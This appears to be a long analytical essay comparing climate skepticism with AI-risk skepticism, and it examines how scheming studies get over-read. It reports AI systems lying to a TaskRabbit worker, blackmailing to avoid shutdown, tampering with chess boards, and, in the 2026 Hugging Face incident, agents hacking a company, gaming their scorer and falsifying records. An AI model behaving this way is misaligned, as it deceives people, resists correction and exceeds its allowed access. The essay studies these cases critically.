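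Coan and colleagues found that climate skeptics did not retreat in stages from "it's not happening" to "it's not us" and then to "it's not bad". Those were the least common of the five types of claim they tracked, and in recent years their share has held steady or fallen. The larger change was that think tanks, which in the early years had criticized climate policies and climate scientists about equally, mostly criticized policies after 2008. By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Barack Obama had promised climate legislation. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House moved toward passing a bill to cap emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policies do harm.

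The think tanks changed their arguments when a law became likely, which looks more like solution aversion than a retreat in the face of evidence. It may also be ordinary politics, since opponents of a bill talk about it while Congress is debating it. The program missed nearly half of the paragraphs that called climate policies harmful, so their true share was probably higher.

Blogs attacked scientists and their work more than anything else throughout the period. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, describes a study of five million climate tweets from 2022 in which more than half of the contrarian claims attacked people such as scientists and activists. One of Coan's co-authors wrote on the same site in 2021 that people still hear the same misleading arguments as in the early 1990s. None of this research followed individuals, so some people may have moved through the stages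 even though the organizations did not.

### Trend, attribution and impact in AI

The AI argument closest to trend skepticism is that apparent progress comes from flawed measurements. In November 2014 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has no proper definition or metric, so nobody can say it is growing exponentially. He also said AI was not following Moore's law, the exponential growth in computing power, though he conceded that its usefulness was heading toward such growth. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, report the argument and reply that a machine needn't be infinitely intelligent to be dangerous. Naam's November 2026 essay on misleading charts makes a better-supported case, but he disputes only how fast AI is improving at real work.

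The attribution argument credits or blames people for what AI does. In September 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, published a commentary crediting much-hyped AI discoveries to scientists who had recast old problems in forms that AI could handle. LeCun applied the same reasoning to bad behavior when he blamed the 2026 Hugging Face break-in on badly designed sandboxes.

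People who make the impact argument accept, at least for the sake of discussion, that AI will be very capable, but deny that it will be dangerous. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in April 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values if people did develop one. LeCun argues that evolution gave humans their drive to control resources and other people, and that engineers have no reason to build such a drive into machines.

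Attribution matters less in the AI debate than in the climate debate. If natural cycles caused global warming, cutting emissions wouldn't stop it, but a break-in by an AI is still a sign of danger if careless engineers caused it, because the next careless engineer may have a more capable AI. The Carnegie argument, however, raises a doubt about capability, because if AI succeeds only when scientists reshape each problem for it, then AI working alone is weaker than its results suggest.

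### Sorting 35 objections

Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic researchers in the field, listed 35 objections in an earlier solo paper, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He divided them into six groups, but the table sorts them under the five climate headings instead.

| Climate claim | AI objections that resemble it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| It's not happening | Superintelligence is too far away, or impossible | 6 |
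| It's not us (for AI, "it's not the machine") | AI can't make plans of its own; it will seek control only if someone programs it to | 2 |
| It's not bad | People can always turn it off; a smarter machine will be kinder | 13 |
| Solutions won't work | Safety research can't start yet, or can't succeed | 4 |
| The scientists are unreliable | Safety researchers don't write code; most AI researchers aren't worried | 3 |
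| None of these | Other problems matter more; smarter beings deserve to replace us | 7 |

The counts are rough because several objections would fit in two rows. Sorting claims this way is hard even for climate skepticism. When Coan's team first tried it with 60 undergraduates, the students agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The table counts kinds of objection, not how often people make them.

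In Yampolskiy's list, objections about control and safety outnumber those about capability by two to one. The list therefore doesn't support the idea that skeptics dismiss AI risk mostly because they expect AI to stay weak, though Yampolskiy had no reason to make it representative.

The objection that fits the stages of climate skepticism worst, and may be among the most common, is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is doing now. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make this argument, which is compatible with believing that AI is improving quickly and could be dangerous one day. It is an argument about priorities, and Swoboda and colleagues evaluate it as one. They find no evidence for one of its premises, that talk of existential risk has increased investment in AI, and consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the increase. The claim that future superintelligence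 deserves to replace humanity fits the stages no better, since the people who make it accept that the danger is real and don't mind it.

Yampolskiy's replies vary in quality. To the objection that superintelligence is too far away, he answers that making it safe may take even longer than building it. This is a good reply because it holds even if the skeptic's forecast is right. To those who think superintelligence is almost certainly impossible, he answers that even a tiny probability outweighs their doubts when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. That reasoning would justify unlimited spending to prevent any imaginable disaster, so it can't show that AI deserves special attention.

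### Did anyone move from one position to the next?

In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier made the attribution argument that the danger lies in what people connect an algorithm to, not in the algorithm itself. In the comments below the essay, Kelly doubted the trend and also said that people could reprogram an AI if they disliked what it did. All three positions therefore appeared on one web page eight years before ChatGPT, and Kelly held two of them. In 2009 AAAI, the society whose fellows Etzioni later surveyed, had also convened a panel that doubted both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control.

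Some of the arguments are much older. In the 19th century Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform", a view that credits the machine's successes to its programmers. Alan Turing answered her in a 1950 paper. In the same paper he described the "heads in the sand" objection, the wish that machines would turn out unable to think because the consequences would be "too dreadful". He thought it too weak to need refuting. This objection is nearly the same as the wishful doubt that critics now attribute to AI skeptics.

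The public record is thin, but a few people have made statements far enough apart in time to compare. In a 2018 article, Steven Pinker called AI systems "idiot savants" with a brittle mastery of their problems. He also mocked the idea that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it, so he already doubted both AI's capabilities and its danger. If Scott Alexander's charge is right, Pinker has retreated repeatedly since GPT-2, but always to another doubt about capability.

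Melanie Mitchell comes closest to the expected pattern. Her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* argued that it is very hard to give a machine a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Three years later she said that a superintelligent system would probably share our values. But she said "if we develop" one, and she also called the warnings unlikely and speculative, so she may have two reasons for not worrying rather than having moved from one to the other.

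Oren Etzioni's views did not move in a clear direction. In 1994 he co-wrote a paper subtitled *A Call to Arms*, for which Yampolskiy calls him an early leader in AI safety. In 2016 he was the best-known critic of Bostrom's warnings, and in 2020 he proposed watching for warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that waiting for these signs is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. But because Etzioni named the signs in advance, others can at least check whether he changes his mind when they appear.

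Yoshua Bengio did change his mind about capability, but he skipped the later stages and went straight to fearing a catastrophe.

AI researchers as a group don't seem to have retreated from doubting AI's progress to doubting its danger either. AI Impacts' 2024 survey found earlier predicted dates for human-level AI than its 2023 survey, but not lower estimates of the risk. This is weak evidence against a retreat, which should have lowered those estimates.

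### Doubt as a political tool

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies risks to humanity's survival, separates intellectual skepticism, which tries to understand a subject better, from politicized skepticism, which has some other goal. His main example of politicized skepticism is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s avoided regulation by spreading the idea that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking causes cancer. Fossil-fuel interests later did the same about global warming. According to Skeptical Science, the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republican politicians in 2002 to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about the climate.

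Baum found only hints of this in AI. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, because earlier grand predictions had failed and governments had cut support. Some public intellectuals seemed to defend a broader view of the world, such as Pinker's account of human progress. Executives at Google's parent company and Facebook had a financial reason to make software look harmless. Baum admitted he had no documents showing Pinker's motives, and that one observer's explanation of Mark Zuckerberg's skepticism might be conjecture.

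Baum nonetheless thought that politicized doubt could work better for AI than it had for tobacco or climate. The people who know most about the risk are often the ones building the technology, as if tobacco farmers were the leading cancer researchers. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence, so the uncertainty may never go away. People who sincerely doubt the risk could also help a campaign without meaning to, if companies quoted them. He suggested that they decline to speak at events where organizers would use them this way.

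A few years later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, publicly doubted speculative predictions of what AI would be able to do. Baum expected roughly this from the industry, but a sincere doubter would have said the same, so sincere and strategic doubt are still hard to tell apart. Baum also foresaw that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, which means his account fits almost anything a company says. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the opposite accusation, that stories about superintelligence serve political ends by drawing governments' attention to speculative future systems.

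Researchers have better evidence on climate skeptics than on AI skeptics because they can trace climate skeptics' funding. Coan and colleagues had funding data for 14 think tanks and found that those most dependent on ten conservative donors devoted more of their output to attacking climate science and scientists. The donors may have changed what the think tanks wrote, or may have chosen think tanks that already agreed with them. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for AI skeptics.

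### Where the comparison fails

Climate scientists have measured rising temperatures, so anyone who denies the warming trend is contradicting direct measurements. Simple laboratory experiments also show how greenhouse gases trap heat, and Rahmstorf (2007) described a broad consensus that people cause most of the change. AI forecasts have no comparable physics behind them because they depend on what intelligence is and how it grows. Baum thought this made agreement among scholars less likely. Nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI, even on a small scale. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy themselves grant that researchers can measure and predict climate change with more confidence.

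Yampolskiy adapts the usual definition of climate change denial to define AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. As evidence of this consensus, he cites open letters that thousands of people signed. But when skeptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that scientists don't settle facts by voting. He even attributes the birth of AI safety outside universities to "skeptic attitudes from the majority of mainstream AI researchers". He can't consistently rely on a consensus while dismissing majorities. In Field's survey, experts were also divided over whether the risks are overstated.

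He also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration are a counterexample, since they didn't lack information, though they may be wrong.

Some doubts about the trend have also been correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and said that it no longer measured coding ability well. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. But among 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers their scores. Skeptics were right to distrust the scores, but the errors ran in both directions, so the audit didn't show that AI was weaker than it seemed.

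Other doubts about capability have held up poorly. In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Bentley wrote that solving a new problem "always requires" inventing another algorithm. Language models now write essays, answer exam questions and program computers using the same basic method, so his argument deserves less weight than criticisms of particular tests.

### What survives of the comparison

Rahmstorf's scheme still helps identify which evidence matters to a particular doubter. Better tests could persuade someone who thinks benchmarks exaggerate progress, but not someone who thinks people can always switch a machine off, because that person needs evidence about control. LeCun used both kinds of argument in Seoul in October 2026, so a stronger language model would be evidence against only part of his case.

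The climate research also suggests that if AI skeptics behave like the think tanks, they will write more about the costs of regulation whenever a government is about to regulate, whatever the latest models can do. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on AI. Researchers could sort several years of articles by claim and compare their dates with those of major bills and AI releases. Koçak and colleagues have already used language models to sort arguments about AI, though for a different purpose. A surge before each bill would show what prompts skeptics to publish, but it wouldn't show that their arguments are insincere or wrong.

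The word "denier" is fair for someone who rejects well-documented facts, such as the Reddit users who called real footage of robots fake. Similarly, Yampolskiy calls it denial to dismiss the risks of existing systems, but he accepts the term "skepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a machine.

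## Do people worried about AI read too much into each advance?

People who fear an AI catastrophe can misjudge evidence too. Their typical error would be drawing a larger conclusion from an AI result than it supports. Little's model of wishful belief also applies to them if they gain something from believing that AI is dangerous.

### What could a worried person gain?

Few people want to believe that everyone will die, so the proposed motives are indirect. One is a sense of purpose. A person trained in mathematics and computer science, who had considered working on AI safety, later decided that biased thinking had caused most of their belief in the danger. They already expected their skills to bring them money, enjoyment, respect and power. Saving humanity would also have given them cosmic significance, so it would have been nice for them if the danger were real.

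The same writer also blamed the words people use to describe AI. "Self-driving car" suggests a well-meaning cab driver who can think about an unfamiliar street, while "pre-driven car" suggests something like a bridge, which works as designed until something unforeseen breaks it. The writer reworded the arguments for AI risk in the second style and no longer found any of them convincing. But that style fits a language model less well than a car whose programmers wrote its rules, because nobody wrote the language model's rules. The writer also thought there was a good case that safety work has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective. That figure leaves no room for a mistake in the argument, so the writer may have replaced one kind of overconfidence with another.

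Another participant in these debates, who is worried about AI, admits to motives such as loyalty to the group and the wish to be proved right after taking a public position. But this person thinks worried people are mostly tempted in the other direction, because many of them are technology enthusiasts who expect safe AI to cure diseases and postpone death, and would love to conclude that it is time to build it. This is an insider's impression, and the person may underestimate how hard it is to change one's mind after years of warning others.

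Career and funding incentives are easier to observe. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Oxford doctoral researcher Harry Mayne says that people in AI safety often talk about showing policymakers "scary demos" to win more funding. He thinks the tactic is valid but wants it kept separate from scientific measurement. Some organizations also specialize in one danger. Apollo Research, for example, studies deception by AI and wants to build a "Science of Scheming", so it would have little work if AI systems turned out never to deceive anyone. But in January 2024 it wrote that evaluations like its own could not yet withstand a court challenge, and it would be odd to publish that if money was its main concern.

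Selection could make a whole field too worried even if nobody in it reasoned badly. Suppose many people read the arguments for AI risk and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the danger. The median estimate is 2%, and people typically differ from it by a factor of about three. If only those who put the risk above 10% care enough to work on it, about 8% of the readers join the field, and the median estimate among them is 15%. Their colleagues then agree with them, and the agreement looks like evidence, although the people who disagreed never joined. Selection can also make AI companies too calm, because some people who think the work might kill everyone won't apply to work there.

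### The chimp who asked for oranges

The most detailed academic version of the charge is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for dangers. The paper compares research on AI "scheming", covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend the AI to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

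Attempts to teach apes sign language began well. A chimp called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped his own chimp, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange, with no grammar, so he may just have learned that signing a lot brought treats. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

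Summerfield and colleagues make four charges against research on AI scheming:

1. **Much of the evidence is anecdotal.** Researchers highlight striking examples without establishing how often such behavior occurs. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had yet passed formal peer review.
2. **Many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions.** In one experiment, a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge after researchers instructed it to. That may show only that models follow instructions.
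3. **The theory is weak.** Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals and treat its wavering between them as sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then informed that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.
4. **The interpretations are exaggerated.** One team concluded that models know when someone is testing them, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. By that logic, a program that sorts indoor photographs from outdoor ones would know whether its own computer was indoors.

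Summerfield and colleagues add that the issue invites motivated reasoning. Most of the researchers they discuss are sincerely concerned about AI and belong to a small, close-knit community that expects AGI soon, so groupthink is a constant risk. But the paper doesn't show that worry distorted any particular result. Mayne and his collaborators reviewed 445 tests of AI across many subjects and found that researchers often fail to define their concepts and claim more than their evidence warrants. If the same faults appear in tests unrelated to catastrophe, fear isn't needed to explain them.

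Several researchers accepted part of the criticism of their work. Evan Hubinger, who helped run some of the experiments, agreed that estimating how likely a model is to misbehave requires good controls. He thought they mattered less for refuting the claim that a model always behaves well, because one clear failure is enough. He rejected the objection to words such as "pretend" and "want", arguing that if a chatbot plays a character, those words describe the character, which is what users deal with. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told Transformer that he felt lumped in with weaker work, although Summerfield and colleagues had praised the control condition in his best-known study.

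The critique also contains errors. In one place it reports that, in 20 to 30% of cases, models *mentioned* a hint they had used, and in another that they *failed* to mention it in 20 to 30% of cases. The result is much more worrying if the first version is correct.

Some worried people might reply that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept any hint of it as evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the size of a danger is no reason to believe in it. They are right, and worried people can justify precautions with weak evidence without calling it strong. For example, if a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a disaster that costs $100 million, it is worth taking whenever the disaster is more than 1% likely.

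### A worker hired to solve a puzzle

A well-known anecdote about AI deception takes up four bullet points in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report from 2023. GPT-4 contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment.

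The story spread widely. A writer in The Spectator Australia concluded that the chatbot had lied "to protect itself" as well as to finish its task. Summerfield and colleagues note that the story also appeared in a New York Times article about how AI could destroy humanity.

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, ran the TaskRabbit test and published a transcript with the exact prompts and account details removed. Skeptics who complain that the transcript isn't public overlook this version. *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the researchers gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit account, a fake human name and a debit card, and told it to hire a person. A researcher operated the web browser for it. When a puzzle blocked GPT-4, it first proposed passing the job to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the worker knew how to solve such puzzles. GPT-4 composed its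 lie to the worker without help, but the last puzzle expired before it could enter the answer, and the attempt ended there.

The transcript still shows that, without being told to lie, GPT-4 produced a plausible lie when the task seemed to call for one, although the fake name may have encouraged it. Nothing in the exchange suggests that it was protecting itself. In the same report, OpenAI said that early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at copying themselves, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC Evals later gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and the agents could complete only the easiest. One agent that was supposed to deceive a volunteer began by researching someone else with the same name.

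ARC Evals also wrote that the TaskRabbit excerpt had received more attention than it expected. Most of the over-reading in this case seems to have happened after the researchers had finished, as one writer after another repeated a short excerpt without its context.

### Blackmail in a made-up company

In May 2025, Anthropic researchers gave several AI models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut the AI down and was having an affair. According to Transformer, all the models tried to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. News outlets ran headlines saying that an AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed, and a speaker mentioned the study in Congress.

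Most coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said they closed off the alternatives to blackmail one by one. If a model tried emailing the chief executive, they added a line to its instructions saying that he was on a plane. Lynch pointed out that the model could still have accepted its replacement. He also said he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks.

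Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the Anthropic team "admit" in supplementary material how contrived the scenario was. Hubinger objected that the team had said so up front whenever it discussed the work. The experiment was similar to loading a bridge until it breaks to find out where it fails. It shows that some models will blackmail a person when almost every other way to reach a goal is closed. It gives no estimate of how often a real office would put a model in that position, which is what most readers of the headlines would want to know. Researchers who set out to shock the public should also expect people to remember the result and forget the conditions.

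### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident, which was not staged to frighten anyone, happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, each in a separate sandbox. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

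Observers worried about AI saw the Hugging Face hack as confirming their fears. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had been considering. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. According to an anonymous explainer website, *The Hugging Face Incident*, humans who did the same would have committed multiple felonies.

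In METR's less dramatic account, the agents seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the test scored them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents assumed that a grader would read the records of their work and penalize cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face to learn about the grader, and some falsified their records. No such grader existed, and their answers would have earned full marks anyway.

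The article in Social Europe calls this "obedience, not rebellion", because the agents were serving a goal that people had given them. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking". He blames the panic on commentators who uncritically accepted the industry's stories about how powerful its products are.

These corrections refute some of the more alarming readings. Agents can want a good mark without having any lasting ambition. According to Social Europe, some even ended their own runs to get information for the others, which conflicts with the idea that a machine will always try to keep itself running. But obedience doesn't fully explain what the agents did. Nobody instructed them to attack a company, their assignment didn't require it, and a minority declined to take part because they considered it unethical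 or outside their task.

The comparison with apes also fails. Once Terrace had shown that Nim was probably just asking for oranges, there was little reason left to think Nim had language. But a similarly dull explanation of the break-in, that training had taught the agents to chase a score, doesn't remove the danger. The argument that we could lose control of AI, as Swoboda and colleagues present it, doesn't depend on a machine rebelling, only on it pursuing some goal in ways its makers didn't want. Mowshowitz was therefore right about the general pattern, although hindsight makes it easier to say "exactly".

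The explainer website's headline claims more than its own note supports. The headline says that 20 agents "wondered if it was wrong". According to the note, in at least 20 transcripts an agent asked itself whether it should take part in the attack, or in other cheating or hacking. An agent could ask that because it had moral doubts or because it doubted that the plan would work. Some transcripts were also fake, 7% of those examined according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, so neither people worried about AI nor those who dismiss the risk can assume that every recorded thought is real.

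### An alarm that proved justified

Some early warnings have held up better than critics expected. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers set AI models to play chess against a far stronger program, and some models tampered with the record of the board instead of playing. Summerfield and colleagues objected that the researchers had also counted moves that were only unexpected as hacks. But they accepted the main claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. The Hugging Face incident later showed, on a much larger scale, that people were right if they took this result as a sign that models under test might attack the scoring instead of doing the task.

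Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for scheming by AI outside the laboratory. They accepted most of the methodological criticisms of laboratory studies, including that contrived experiments are weak evidence of how AI behaves in ordinary use. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI that people had shared on the social network X from October 2025 to March 2026. After scoring each report for credibility and removing duplicates, they counted 698 incidents. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. Several of the behaviors had previously appeared only in experiments.

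Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject can't easily explain the increase. Wider use of AI agents might explain it. If five times as many people had given agents access to their files, the count could have risen that much even if the agents behaved no differently. The 698 incidents can't be read as a rate either, because the researchers searched for posts that mentioned both AI and scheming. None of the incidents was catastrophic, and many were "scheming-related", a category that includes an AI disobeying a user without hiding it.

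These findings support a warning that models sometimes deceive or disobey people in everyday use. They do not establish the stronger claim that Wiblin made at about the same time, when introducing an interview with Apollo's chief executive. He wrote that models knowingly deceive people to achieve goals of their own, and that this was "happening regularly in deployment today". Lying for such goals would be much more worrying than lying to finish an assigned job, as GPT-4 did to the TaskRabbit worker.

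A person can read too much into single results and still underestimate where AI is heading. Someone who wrongly decided in 2023 that GPT-4 had lied to save itself might never have guessed that three years later hundreds of agents would cooperate in a real attack. Mowshowitz admits to something like this when he says that LessWrong readers would have dismissed the July events as too neat if somebody had posted them as fiction. Even the more worried forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI.

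### Does over-reading feed doubt?

Summerfield and colleagues warn that work which isn't credible damages the whole field, and Higgins thinks the hyperbole about Hugging Face has already done harm. The clearest example is David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar at the time. After *Lessons from a Chimp* appeared, he claimed it showed that AI evaluations rest on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better research because they thought the risks deserved to be taken seriously. An exaggerated result made the evaluations easier to attack, but Sacks might well have dismissed them without it, so his remark doesn't show that over-reading changed his mind.

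The person who once hoped for cosmic significance is a better example, because they did become much more skeptical of AI risk after noticing how they had come to believe in it. That was a good reason to re-examine the arguments, but rejecting them on that ground alone would be the genetic fallacy.

Over-reading can also produce doubt in someone who reasons well. Suppose a reader believes a report that GPT-4 lied to protect itself, then learns about the researcher's hint. She should drop that conclusion and trust the next alarming story from the same source less, just as Ben, in the earlier example, trusted a company less after watching it exaggerate. But she has no reason to rate GPT-4 lower than she did before she heard the story, because a bad argument for a claim isn't evidence against it.

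No published experiment seems to have measured how often this happens. One could give a third of its participants the TaskRabbit story as newspapers reported it, then the transcript a week later. Another third would get an accurate account from the start, and the rest would get an unrelated article. All would then rate what GPT-4 could do and how likely an AI catastrophe is. If the first group gave lower ratings than the second, the exaggeration, once corrected, would have left people less convinced than an accurate account did. Comparing both groups with the third would show whether the story had made people more worried.

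## How much should one new AI result change anyone's mind?

How much a new AI result should change the minds of doubters and worriers depends on what each group expected beforehand, and the same rules of probability apply to both. Yet the two groups often argue about a result as if it had to favor one side.

### Today's estimate and tomorrow's

A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she sees a 30% chance of powerful AI by 2040 and is waiting for a test result. If she thinks the result is equally likely to raise her estimate to 40% or lower it to 20%, her estimate is consistent. If she thinks the result is equally likely to raise it to 40% or leave it at 30%, the average is 35%, and her estimate should already be 35%.

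This rule requires only that the average expected change be zero, so people can sometimes foresee the direction of their own updates, although the rule is sometimes misstated as saying they can't. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. She should be 99% sure that the newspaper will make her more confident. But she would gain only one percentage point if she is right and would lose 99 if she is wrong, so the average change is zero.

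A result that both sides expected should change neither side's view much. Suppose Dora puts the chance of powerful AI by 2040 at 20% and Frank puts it at 80%. A company is about to release a model, and they agree that it is 99% likely to beat its predecessor at programming if powerful AI is coming by 2040, and 94% likely if it isn't. Dora is therefore 95% confident that the new model will do better, and Frank is 98% confident.

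| | Chance of powerful AI before the release | If the model is better | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 20% | 20.8% | 4% |
| Frank | 80% | 80.8% | 40% |

If the model is better, Frank and Dora should each change their estimate by less than one point, because both were almost certain it would be. If they had been completely certain, the result wouldn't change their estimates at all. Frank can't claim that it proves him right, and Dora has nothing to explain away. Both would learn much more from a failure.

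The rule also limits how much a result can raise an estimate. If someone thought a result had probability q, seeing it can multiply any of her other probabilities by at most 1/q. A result she thought 95% likely can raise an estimate of 20% to 21% at most, while one she thought 10% likely could raise an estimate tenfold. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, so it could have justified multiplying some of their estimates by as much as 43. This is only an upper limit, and a superforecaster may reasonably think that contest mathematics is weak evidence about extinction. Another of the tournament's questions, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, could provide a more direct surprise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

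### Being alarmed in advance

Carlsmith wrote *Predictable updating about AI risk* because he had seen many people become much more worried about AI after trying a new model, even when they had expected models to improve. He had a similar reaction in April 2023, when he read about an experiment that put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where they threw a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that we ourselves live in a simulation. Then he realized that a year earlier he would have been nearly certain that somebody would soon do such an experiment.

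He thinks a distant danger feels less real than a present one, and that this distorts people's estimates. In his example, GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". Someone thinking about it from far away might put the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for a total of 18%. But if she would put the chance at 50% once she met such a model, her total should have been 42% from the start. The inconsistency could also lose her money. She would agree in advance that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes, because she expects the ticket to be worth $20. When the time comes, she thinks it is worth $50.

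The same reasoning limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. An estimate can have at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold. David Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million therefore implies at least 99.99% confidence that he would never see evidence that raised it above 0.2%. Carlsmith also imagines a skeptic who will stay below 1 in 1,000 until the argument for AI risk appears in a journal such as *Nature*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening, and that it would take her above 1%, she should already be above 1 in 1,000.

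People worried about AI face the same limits. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is at most a 1% chance that her confidence will ever drop to 99%. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard a worried person say offhandedly that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That is incoherent, because if seeing a model deceive its testers would make him more worried, then seeing it stay honest under the same tests must make him less worried, at least slightly.

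### Objections to Carlsmith's advice

One objection is that the future self may be wrong. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't adopt that estimate now. Carlsmith agrees, and says that when to trust one's future self is a matter of judgment. He usually trusts his future self more because that self will have seen more, but he thinks he should also listen if that self is less afraid. The advice therefore depends on having good reasons to trust one's later reaction, and fear on meeting a fluent machine may be a poor guide to what the machine can do.

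Some people can also coherently expect to become more worried without being worried now, like the passenger in the boat who sees no sign about the waterfall. This justifies expecting only small increases. She can expect her estimate of the risk to rise from 8% to 10%, but if it reaches 50% after an uneventful mile, either she has seen something surprising or her first estimate was wrong.

Estimates of AI risk also swing with mood. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom sounds suspiciously specific to him. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at a time, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, when someone's estimate jumps on the day of a product launch, the launch may have reminded them of evidence they already had more than it gave them new evidence.

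The last objection is that people may use the rule to defend an old mistake. Carlsmith soon more than doubled his own 5%, a change that under the rule he should have thought less than 50% likely. He isn't sure the evidence in between justified the change, and he thinks the 5% may simply have been a mistake. In that case, he advises saying "oops" and moving to the better number. A skeptic who has said 1 in 5 million shouldn't stay near that number only because a large change would make her look inconsistent.

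### Measuring how much someone changes her mind

Carlsmith's rule concerns a person's expectations about her own future, which others can't see. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the same principle into a test that outsiders can run on a record of someone's probabilities. A rational person who changes her mind a lot should, on average, also become much more certain.

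The test uses two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when she is sure. For an honest updater,

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

The proof is short. If her probability is now p and will next be p′, the expected squared change is the average of p′² minus p², because the average of p′ is p. The expected fall in uncertainty simplifies to the same expression. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the chance that both land heads. That chance starts at 25%, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero, a movement (total squared change) of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the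 uncertainty that the tosses remove.

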